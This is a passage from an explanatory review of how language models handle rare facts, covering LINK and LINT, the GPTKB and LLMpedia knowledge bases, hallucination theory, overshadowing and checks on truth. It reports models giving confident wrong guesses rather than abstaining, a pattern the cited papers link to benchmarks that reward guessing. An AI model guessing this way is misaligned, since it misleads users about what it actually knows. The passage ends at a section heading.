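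Re-ranking towards high likelihood barely changed the accuracy of InstructGPT's common statements and slightly lowered that of GPT-4's, so a common-sounding statement was no more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

When the researchers replaced re-ranking with random selection, the likelihoods of the common and rare sets overlapped too much to tell the sets apart. LINK therefore needs the re-ranker for rarity and the critic for truth.

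Using a stronger generator, GPT-4 instead of InstructGPT, made little difference to the complete system. Accuracy on rare statements was 2 points lower, and the likelihoods were similar. GPT-4 was clearly better without the critic, so the critic seems to make up for most of InstructGPT's mistakes.

The sampled rules may make LINK look better than it is. LINK scored 91% on rare statements for these rules, and GPT-4 with plain instructions scored 74%, a difference of 17 points. The difference was less than 6 points in the main evaluation.

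### The LINT data set

Li and colleagues used LINK to build LINT (Logic-Induced-Long-Tail), a collection of 108,586 statements in four domains.

| Domain | Common statements | Rare statements | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural properties | 16,788 | 16,669 | 139 |
| Time | 15,143 | 15,317 | 81 |
| Outcomes and effects | 14,966 | 15,010 | 132 |
| Location | 7,323 | 7,370 | 65 |
| Total | 54,220 | 54,366 | 417 |

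There are 149 rules about people and 268 about objects. The common and rare statements for each rule have the same form, which makes it easier to compare how models handle them. GPT-4 did somewhat worse on the rare ones.

The collection contains far fewer separate facts than statements, because one rule can combine the same terms in many ways. For example, ten small drums and ten large ones would be enough for 100 statements that a bag too small for a particular small drum cannot hold a particular large one. If the error rate in the judges' sample held across the collection, about 17,000 statements would be faulty. Anyone using LINT as an answer key would do best to start with the statements that people have checked.

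### Is the result circular?

LINK selects statements for low likelihood, and δ measures how low their likelihood is, so LINK's design nearly guarantees a positive δ.

The result was not quite guaranteed, because Llama selected the statements and InstructGPT scored them. It shows that terms unlikely under one model also tend to be unlikely under another. InstructGPT also generated the terms, but this overlap does not explain the result, because the likelihoods were similar when GPT-4 generated the terms instead. The agreement between models may reflect similar training text rather than how often people write the facts down.

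Li and colleagues argue that selecting by likelihood does not automatically produce a clear separation, because re-ranking GPT-4's finished lists did not. But the two sets in that test shared most of their statements, so they could not have separated much.

The comparison also does not show that LINK's advantage comes from working step by step. For any fixed pool of finished statements, ranking them all once by likelihood and keeping the least likely gives the lowest average likelihood. LINK's advantage must therefore come from a larger pool, a stricter cutoff, or prompts that lead to rarer candidates.

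LINK can certainly draw on a larger pool of candidates than a plain request does. If the limit of 200 applies to a rule's whole list, the allergy rule could take 4 calls for allergens, 600 for ingredients and 800 for dishes, while a plain request for 200 statements takes 4 calls in total. A fairer test would have GPT-4 write as many candidates as LINK examines, apply the same critic, and keep the least likely statements, up to the number LINK keeps. If the results matched LINK's, the separate steps would be unnecessary.

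None of this would show whether the facts are rare in written text. Testing that requires a measure that wasn't used in the selection, such as a count of documents that mention both bagna càuda and anchovies.

### Rare sentences and rare facts

Anyone counting how often a fact appears would also have to decide which fact to count. Probably few people have written that someone with a fish allergy cannot eat bagna càuda, but almost every recipe for the dish lists anchovies, so the statement is rarer than the knowledge needed to infer it.

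In some domains, even LINT's common statements must be almost unknown in ordinary writing. One is that a plant that vanished in the Paleolithic era cannot surround Notre-Dame de Paris. The matching rare statement is about Classical Greece and Belém Tower, a monument in Lisbon. Both follow from well-documented dates, but probably nobody had written either before. The two differ in how familiar their names are, but both would belong in the tail if rarity were measured by counting the documents that state each claim.

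LINK is also restricted to facts that models are likely to know, which excludes very obscure material. Its rules cover dishes, instruments and monuments, not the founding years of small towns. High accuracy on LINT's rare statements therefore does not mean that LINK would work equally well for the hardest questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

### What the generator knows

Several models and a group of researchers contribute to each statement.

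| Part of the result | Source |
|---|---|
| The inference | Researchers' patterns, which GPT-4 made more specific |
| The candidate terms | InstructGPT |
| The check on truth | Flan-T5-XXL |
| The selection for rarity | Llama 7B |

The experiment shows that InstructGPT can produce terms that are both unusual and correct when prompted for many examples from a narrow category. The re-ranker cannot add dishes, so every dish in the rare set must have come from InstructGPT. Plain instructions therefore failed at least partly because of their wording.

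LINK does not show that InstructGPT knows which of its unusual suggestions are true. A model that listed dishes almost at random would also include some that contain butter, and a good critic would find them. InstructGPT is far better than random, but only a third of its rare statements are correct before checking, so the final 91% depends heavily on the critic. LINK therefore gives much stronger evidence that the statements are true than that the model knows them and did not guess.

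One could test this by turning the accepted statements back into questions. If InstructGPT consistently named anchovies when asked in different ways which fish goes into bagna càuda, the fact would count as known in Calderon and colleagues' sense. If it named a different fish each time, the search would have selected a lucky guess. One could test the critic the same way, since it also needs some knowledge of the dish to approve the statement for the right reason.

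### Later work

Later studies also test models on rare material, but they mostly choose it in other ways. Three of LINK's researchers co-wrote one such study, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the model OLMo-2 13B had to count how often one fruit appears in a list. The lists used fruits whose names occur between a thousand and ten million times in an open training collection. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 43.1% on ordinary lists to 19.2% on the versions meant to be rare.

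Counting how often names appear in the training text avoids the circularity of using a model's likelihood to define rarity. But the rare versions also included longer lists, which are harder to count regardless of the fruits in them, so the drop cannot be attributed to rarity alone. The task also tests reasoning about rare words rather than knowledge of rare facts.

*CoLoTa* (Toroghi et al.) keeps the reasoning the same while changing the entities, much as LINK's templates do, but it uses Wikidata instead of likelihood to choose obscure entities.

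*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) also tests the link between obscurity and likelihood, but without selecting for likelihood first. It measures how well models turn database facts into sentences in English, Italian and Spanish. The researchers ranked the entities in each category, such as artists, by their number of Wikidata entries and set a cut-off based on the top 20%. An entity counted as rare if it fell below the cut-off and had a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages. The Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel counts as rare, while London and Google count as common.

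They then computed the perplexity of the names alone under Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It was generally higher for the rare entities. This gives LINK's approach some outside support, since names that are obscure by one measure also tend to be unlikely under a model. The reverse need not hold, because a famous name with an unusual spelling can also have a high perplexity. And because the test used names without any claims attached, it supports treating low likelihood as a sign that an entity is obscure, but not that a particular fact about it is rare.

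## What comes out when a model is questioned entity by entity?

Recursive elicitation lists what a model can state without anyone deciding in advance what to ask about. Software prompts the model for facts about one entity, picks out the other entities in the answers, and repeats the process for each of them. The largest list so far has 100 million statements, but it is much less certain how many of them are both rare and true.

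### How the questioning spreads

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, used the method on GPT-4o-mini, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model returned triples about him, including his affiliation with MIT and his birthplace, Everett in Massachusetts. A second prompt separated named things from plain values such as dates, and the named things, including MIT and Everett, joined a queue of subjects to ask about. The software asks about everything one step from Bush before anything two steps away. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

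The prompt suggests giving many facts about popular subjects and perhaps five or ten about others. If the model does not know a subject, it should return an empty list. GPT-4o-mini produced no facts for half of the 5.8 million names it was asked about.

A fixed test can only cover subjects its designers thought of, a limitation these researchers call availability bias. When a model is asked openly for rare facts, it tends to pick familiar subjects. In recursive elicitation, the software supplies the subject of every question, as in recall. It can ask about an obscure name once that name has appeared in an answer about a related subject. LINK also breaks open generation into narrower questions, but it follows a fixed rule, whereas recursive elicitation bases its next questions on the model's answers.

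The search can spread fast. If every entity led to 16 new ones, the fifth layer alone would contain about a million (16⁵ = 1,048,576). In practice, most links lead back to entities the search has already found.

Each answer also covers only part of what could be said about the entity. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave this kind of prompt to 20 models for 500 entities from Wikipedia and compared the replies with facts from each entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. No model stated more than 35% of these facts, so a fact missing from a model's answer may still be in its weights.

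### GPTKB v1.5 and its audit

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. The run covered ten layers, took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. A second model judged 1,000 triples against web search results and marked 75.5% as true, 5.0% as plausible and 19.5% as false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. The rest could not be judged, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

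*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined how these results change with distance from Bush. The five researchers, four of whom had helped to build the knowledge base, sampled 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer. The share of entities with a Wikidata entry averaged 43% per layer and fell as the search went deeper, but the accuracy of the triples showed no clear decline. They conclude that GPT-4.1 has consistent knowledge well into the long tail.

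The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because with only 100 triples per layer, a difference of less than about 12 points between two layers could plausibly be due to chance. The figure also covers only the facts the model stated. GPT-4.1's accuracy could stay steady because it gave fewer facts about obscure entities, or easier ones, such as which country a village is in.

In the earlier GPT-4o-mini version, quality did fall with distance. By the tenth layer, web searches confirmed about 70% of the entities, and only a little over 20% were in Wikidata. Some of the others were made up to continue a series, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

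### Statements that the checks could not settle

To check a triple from GPTKB v1.5, the software searched the web for its subject and object and gave the top five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the triple true, plausible or false. There was no label for missing evidence, so a true triple that the snippets did not cover could be labelled plausible or false.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined by hand 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32, the object was wrong, usually because the model had named something related. Nine had garbled relations. One of these, for example, gave a television series' catalogue number in a film database as its "method". The other nine had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous or obscure, such as a British Army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811. If this sample is typical, about 4% of the knowledge base belongs to the last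 group, which contains inventions and possibly some rare facts.

A related project, *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), used the same kind of search to have GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles. It has a separate label for claims that the evidence does not settle. The table compares the three projects, with both "plausible" and "implausible" counted as undecided.

| Project | Model questioned | True | Undecided | False |
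|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| LLMpedia | GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the labels and the evidence also differ. GPT-5-mini's share of false claims is low partly because the method counts a claim as undecided when the sources don't address it.

In LLMpedia, the share of supported claims fell from 84.6% two steps from Bush to 56.0% six steps away. The undecided share rose from 14.4% to 43.0%, while the false share stayed at about 1%. Wikipedia covers the subjects of all these articles, so even an entity with its own page can have many facts the page does not mention.

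Saeed and Razniewski interpret the undecided claims as knowledge that the model has but the evaluation cannot verify. The data don't establish this, because they would look the same if the model had made up details that no source contradicts. Their later guide to the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), acknowledges that the evidence cannot distinguish long-tail knowledge from plausible hallucination.

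### GPTKB 2.0

The earlier GPTKB versions used names as identifiers, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* shared one entry, while the river Elbe had several. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses this with GPTKB 2.0, released in August. GPT-5.1 supplies the facts and writes a one-sentence description of each new entity. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, checks whether a name refers to an existing entity, using the triple and these descriptions. GPTKB 2.0 distinguishes 309 entities called "Faculty of Law".

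After 70 days, GPTKB 2.0 contained 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. It is smaller than GPTKB v1.5, but it merges duplicates, and the researchers had questioned GPT-5.1 about only roughly a million of the entities. The difference in size therefore does not mean that GPT-5.1 contains less knowledge.

Its reported accuracy is much higher, at 94.5% by human judgement and 92.8% by an automated judge that could search the web. Both the human and automated judges used the descriptions GPT-5.1 wrote. The paper also compares three automated judges on what it calls the bare task, which apparently omits the descriptions.

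| Judge | Description supplied | True | Undecided | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 200 triples | Yes | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Automated judge, 1,000 triples | Yes | 92.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apparently not | 83.9% | 14.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apparently not | 76.2% | 22.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed search queries | Apparently not | 79.9% | 0.2% | 19.9% |

A description can help a judge work out which John Stewart a triple is about, but a wrong description can also make a wrong triple look right, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate manual check without descriptions, 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples were true. The measured accuracy of GPTKB 2.0 therefore ranges from about 76% to 95%, depending on how it is checked.

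The headline figures also overstate the improvement over GPTKB v1.5. The judge for v1.5 was another Llama model using fixed search queries, and it marked 19.5% of triples false, almost the same share as Llama 4 Scout did here. The closest comparison is therefore 75.5% true for v1.5 and 79.9% for GPTKB 2.0. Some of the improvement is probably real, since manual checks found 14% of triples false in v1.5 and 2% in GPTKB 2.0.

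### What the tail figures measure

Hu and colleagues describe most of GPTKB 2.0 as long-tail because 83.6% of its entities occur fewer than five times and 55.6% only once. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata.

The counts show how often GPT-5.1 mentioned an entity in this search, not how often people write about it. A well-known bridge might come up only in the answer about its town. The search also stopped early, and further answers would have mentioned many of the same entities again.

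How often an entity occurs in the knowledge base is only loosely related to its obscurity outside it. Among the entities missing from Wikidata, 62.5% occur once and 89% occur fewer than five times. It follows that about 41% of the entities that occur once are missing from Wikidata, compared with about 25% of those that occur five times or more.

An entity missing from Wikidata may be real but obscure, invented by the model, listed under another name, or too specific for a separate entry. To find out how many exist, Hu and colleagues checked all the missing entities in their sample. They confirmed 90.5%, judged 4.9% plausible and found no evidence for 4.6%. If these shares hold for the whole knowledge base, about 530,000 of its entities missing from Wikidata could be confirmed and 56,000 could not. One entity for which they found no evidence is "God and Fatherland", supposedly the official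 English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

This is the best evidence that recursive elicitation reaches real entities beyond a standard reference list. GPT-5, by contrast, mostly produced easy questions when asked to write a test. However, the check confirms only that the entities exist. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the statements about them, and some of those statements are easy to guess. For example, one true triple places Calusa Beach in Monroe County, Florida, which anyone who knew the beach was in the Florida Keys could guess, because most of the Keys belong to that county.

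A model that invents names endlessly would look even better on both measures, because invented names would mostly occur once and be missing from Wikidata, just like real long-tail entities. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) reports searches restricted to ancient Babylon. With English prompts, GPT-4.1-mini always finished, after about three hours and 1,700 entities, but its runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout, prompted in English, had not finished after 96 hours and 440,000 entities, and most of its triples were hallucinated. Another model kept adding syllables to a king's name, and each version counted as a new entity.

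### Do repeated runs find the same rare facts?

Repeated runs find some of the same rare facts, but they agree less on obscure entities than on popular ones. Giordano and Razniewski ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times with identical settings on each of three topics: Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They measured agreement between two runs as the number of entities that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the series and 0.51 for the index. For two runs of equal size, 0.33 means that they share about half their entities.

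For Babylon, agreement between runs was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements. If close variants in wording count as matches, about 49% of the entities missing from Wikidata and 72% of those in the top quarter had a match in another run.

The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 20,859 appeared in at least two runs and 1,160 in all ten. In an average run, about 28% of the triples appeared in no other run and 10% appeared in every run. Only identically worded triples count as matches, so these figures understate how often the runs agree on the facts.

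An entity can be missing from a run for reasons other than a gap in the model's knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 entities from the first run that seemed to be missing from the second. For ten, the second run never reached the entity that had led to them in the first. Five were there under slightly different names. In three cases the fact linking to the entity was missing, and in two the software had classified a name as a plain value.

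This affects rare entities most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each link in a chain has an 80% chance of appearing in a given run. An entity at the end of a single chain of three links would appear in about 51% of runs, while a popular entity at the end of five independent chains of the same length would appear in about 97%. The rare entity would be missing from nearly half the runs even if the model could always answer questions about it.

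Starting from a different entity or raising the temperature from 0 to 1 left agreement almost unchanged, at 0.33 and 0.32. Changing the language of the prompt reduced agreement to 0.06 after translation into English, though translation errors probably explain part of the drop.

The subjects covered overlap less between different models. In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of three models' searches, which all started from Bush. Only 20,417 subjects, or 17% of each model's list, appeared in all three. They regard this as a real difference in knowledge, but the searches were unfinished, so some missing subjects may have been further down a model's queue.

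Combining several runs can give a more stable list. For Babylon, Giordano and Razniewski kept the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which left 12,738. They did not check whether these triples were true, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. The filter also probably removes a larger share of rare facts than of common ones, because obscure entities recur least often.

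## How can a rare true statement be told from an invented one?

Rare true statements and invented ones look alike on most measures of rarity. A proxy model gives both a low likelihood, and a web search may find nothing to confirm or refute either, as happened with many statements from GPTKB and LLMpedia. Ways to separate them include comparing several answers from the same model, measuring its confidence, offering it alternatives and consulting an outside source. These checks tend to work least well where facts are rarest, and there is also a mathematical reason to expect many falsehoods there.

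### How many facts has the model never seen?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of its training documents that state a fact that appears in no other. The proof uses the Good–Turing method of estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a training collection has 10,000 documents, each stating one fact, and 2,000 of the facts appear exactly once. Facts that appear only once are called monofacts, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, here 20%. If another 750 facts appear twice each and 650 appear ten times each, the collection holds only 3,400 different facts, but the monofact rate is still 20% because it is a share of documents.

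If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that it states a monofact, which none of the remaining documents contains. A newly written document is in much the same position as the removed one, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that it states a fact the collection lacks is also about 20%.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also occur, on average, with that probability in real text. About 20% of new documents state facts that were not in the training data, so about 20% of a calibrated model's output must also be unseen statements. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and almost all plausible unseen statements are false, so about 20% of its output is false.

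The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a distribution that does not change.
- The training text contains no errors.
- Far more plausible statements are false than true.
- The facts are arbitrary, so that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

With a probability of at least 99%, the following then holds for n documents:

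rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

In the example, 7/√n is 0.07. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the third term is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore make false statements at least 13% of the time. With 100 million documents and the same monofact rate, it would make them at least 19.9% of the time.

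For some kinds of fact, the formula gives no useful minimum error rate. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term is 0.82 and the minimum falls below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) replaces this term with a much smaller one and extends the proof to questions and to replies of "I don't know". This version needs more data, because its correction for sample size is 0.90 at 10,000 examples. At 100 million examples, if the monofact rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 18%.

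Monofacts matter because a collection with many facts seen only once probably lacks many others. The theorem does not imply that the model gets the monofacts themselves wrong, and the model could reproduce all 2,000 perfectly.

A model's rarest statements are much more likely to be false than its statements overall. The Good–Turing method also estimates the share of new text that will repeat facts seen exactly once, as twice the number of facts seen twice divided by the number of documents. In the example, this is 2 × 750 ÷ 10,000, or 15%. If a model matched these frequencies, 65% of its output would be facts it had seen at least twice, 15% would be monofacts and 20% would be unseen statements, nearly all false. Falsehoods would then make up about 20% of all its statements, but about 57% of those it had seen at most once. Selecting rare statements therefore also selects more false ones, which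 is why LINK needed a critic.

### How far the theorem applies

Real training text breaks all four assumptions to some extent. Models also invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places online and should have a low monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem does not explain these errors, which may instead come from the models' limited capacity.

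Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship empirically. When they treated the formula as an equation, the weights of the monofact rate and miscalibration varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so the monofact rate is a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims that readers may confuse. The first is that a calibrated model must make some false statements if the share of unseen facts is larger than the error terms, and the second is that its rate of false statements roughly equals that share.

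The fourth assumption also excludes facts that follow a pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If a quarter of the plausible statements a model generates are true, it produces one new true statement for every three false ones. In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more monofacts correctly predicted more results that came after their training. Such a statement can be rare and true, but the model has inferred or guessed it, so it doesn't meet the condition that the model already knows the fact.

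### Why models guess

A model can avoid inventing facts by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for this reason. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never errs, but it is not calibrated, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Later training can also make a model more truthful but less calibrated.

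Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

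"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model, in each question, how many points it loses for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper in the journal Nature. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models had therefore been giving many answers that they could have withheld. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all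 four models tested had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The rate's denominator includes questions the model declined but excludes those it answered correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates for three older models: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

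These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but they are easy to misread as shares of all questions. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, and its 86% rate applies only to the other 43%. That makes 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones, or about 0.65 wrong answers per correct one. Live in the Future divided 86% by 57% and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one.

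The rate affects how far a user can trust an answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 86%, the first answers about 34 of the other 40 wrongly, so 64% of its answers are right. With a rate of 36%, the second answers about 14 of them wrongly, so 81% of its answers are right. The fact that the second model gives an answer is therefore better evidence that the answer is true. But a low rate does not show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

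### When a popular fact displaces a rare one

Some wrong answers come from familiar facts that don't fit the question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly linked to the politician that the word "singer" had too little effect on the answer. The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing.

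To measure it, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Each pair of statements shares most of its text but differs in one part and in the correct ending, as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" do. One kind of statement appeared more often than the other, in ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The measure of overshadowing is

R = P(popular ending | rare prompt) / P(popular ending | popular prompt)

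If R is 0, the model never gives the popular ending to the rare prompt. If R is 1, it gives the popular ending equally often to both prompts, so the distinguishing words have no effect.

R rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 5:1 to 50:1 adds as much overshadowing as going from 10:1 to 100:1. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to its distinguishing part. The effect of length fits GPT-4's error about the 1996 novel *Choke*, where the year was the only detail in the question that ruled out the better-known book.

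The effect of size is surprising because larger models generally answer more questions about rare facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more, merging rare statements into similar popular ones. Their training data were tiny and contained little except competing pairs, so the result may not apply to models trained on ordinary text. They also found that popular facts tended to displace less frequent ones in OLMo, an open model with public training data. Their remedy compares the model's predictions with and without the distinguishing words, then gives more weight to what those words add. It improved results by 27.9% on their own overshadowing test.

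*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar pattern in real questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. Depending on the subject, about 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about half of all wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if popularity played no part.

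The medians differ more clearly between subjects. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the city it named had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct city. When it got a director wrong, the median was 5 for the name it gave and 21 for the correct one. ChatGPT therefore often seems to replace the correct birthplace with a more popular one, but this kind of replacement does not explain most of its errors about directors.

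### When a model could give a vaguer answer

A model could also replace a rare fact with a more general one. For example, the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria. A speaker unsure of the state could say he was born in Australia, which is true but less informative and much easier to guess. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, name this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can while asserting only what they know.

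They found that models mostly do not retreat in this way. The test used about 4,500 samples covering eight relations, such as places of birth and company headquarters. For each real subject, a model also invented names with a similar background. The Pythia models they tested were trained only on the Pile, so the researchers could check how often a sample of the names occurred in it. The median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names, depending on the relation, and between 0 and 2 for invented ones.

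Two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, then completed sentences about both kinds of subject. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers, even for people who did not exist. In a second test, the researchers compared the likelihoods of correct generic endings, such as "a region in his country", with those of incorrect specific ones. The smaller models assigned higher likelihoods to the generic endings, but the larger models assigned higher likelihoods to the incorrect specific ones.

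In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a simple classifier reading the models' internal calculations could still tell real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen real name higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another classifier could predict whether the coming answer would be specific. The models therefore had the information they needed to retreat from a specific answer, but did not use it.

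Pythia models only continue text, and encyclopedias and news reports usually name a birthplace. Models tuned as assistants may fall back on vaguer answers more often. Anyone who tests them on rare facts should therefore score answers for specificity as well as truth. Otherwise, "Australia" will count as knowing Peiper's birthplace.

### Why the same check works less well in the tail

Even if a check worked equally well on common and rare statements, its results would be less trustworthy for rare ones, because a smaller share of them are true to begin with. Suppose a check accepts 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. If 95% of a set of common statements are true, about 99% of those that pass are true. Among the rarest statements in the example with 10,000 documents, only 43% are true, so about 75% of those that pass are true.

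In practice, rare facts also make the checks themselves less accurate. Each check has its own ways of failing.

| Check | A false statement can pass because | A true rare statement can fail because |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | The model repeats the same popular error | The model recalls the fact only some of the time |
| Confidence | The wrong answer is closely associated with the subject | The names are unfamiliar |
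| Recognition among alternatives | The wording gives the expected answer away | A better-known wrong option is on the list |
| Outside sources | The source contains the same error | No accessible source covers the fact |

### Agreement between answers

A model that hasn't stored a person's birthday may give a different date each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did, so disagreement between its answers is a useful warning. In the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from two scores in the paper, one that ignores errors and one that subtracts a point for each error.

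| Model | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after | Remaining answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 63 |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude's. It also removed more than a quarter of Grok 4's correct answers. A quarter of the GPT-5 answers that passed were still wrong, so a model often makes the same mistake twice.

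SimpleQA's questions are difficult, but the experiment did not separate rare facts from common ones. The drawback is probably greater for rare facts, since Calderon and colleagues found that even a strong model is less consistent at recalling the rare facts it encodes than the popular ones.

A model is likely to repeat a popular error when asked the same question again. In Ni and colleagues' data, only 13% of the wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave were distinct, so a second attempt could easily name the same wrong city. Rewording the question helps little if every version keeps the words that cause the error. For example, five different ways of asking GPT-4 who wrote *Choke* would all include the famous title. Asking what Stuart Woods published in 1996 would be a more independent test, although models are worse at answering reversed questions.

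### Confidence

The simplest sign of confidence is whether the model hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

The study did not compare rare and common facts, but one of its tests is relevant to obscure names, which several people may share. Some questions did not specify what they referred to, so a model had to choose a meaning. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions included the model's assumption or a mention of the missing information. A confident answer about John Stewart may therefore be accurate but describe a different John Stewart from the one the user meant.

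The probability a model gives its answer is also a poor guide to whether the answer is true. Ni and colleagues found that six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, gave the tokens of wrong answers an average probability of 0.765. This fell to 0.254 when the researchers adjusted it using the popularity of the entities and how often those entities occur together. The match between confidence and correctness improved less, from 77.1% to 83.7%. Correct answers usually occurred with the subject more often than wrong ones did, so the adjustment would probably also lower confidence in a true fact that few documents mention.

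A classifier that reads a model's internal calculations can detect information missing from its output, as Gekhman and colleagues found. But the classifier may be picking up something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge about the subject, so a wrong answer that draws on real associations with the subject produces states much like those of a correct one.

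These associated errors occur mostly with popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama 3 8B's answers were correct and 1% were associated errors, so most of its errors were of the kind that internal signals can detect. This makes internal confidence more promising for rare facts than for common ones. With so few correct answers, however, a detector that rejected everything would be right 95% of the time and find no rare facts. A classifier that recognises familiar names, like the one Srinivas and colleagues trained, also can't show whether the model knows a particular fact about a person, such as their birthplace.

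### Recognition among alternatives

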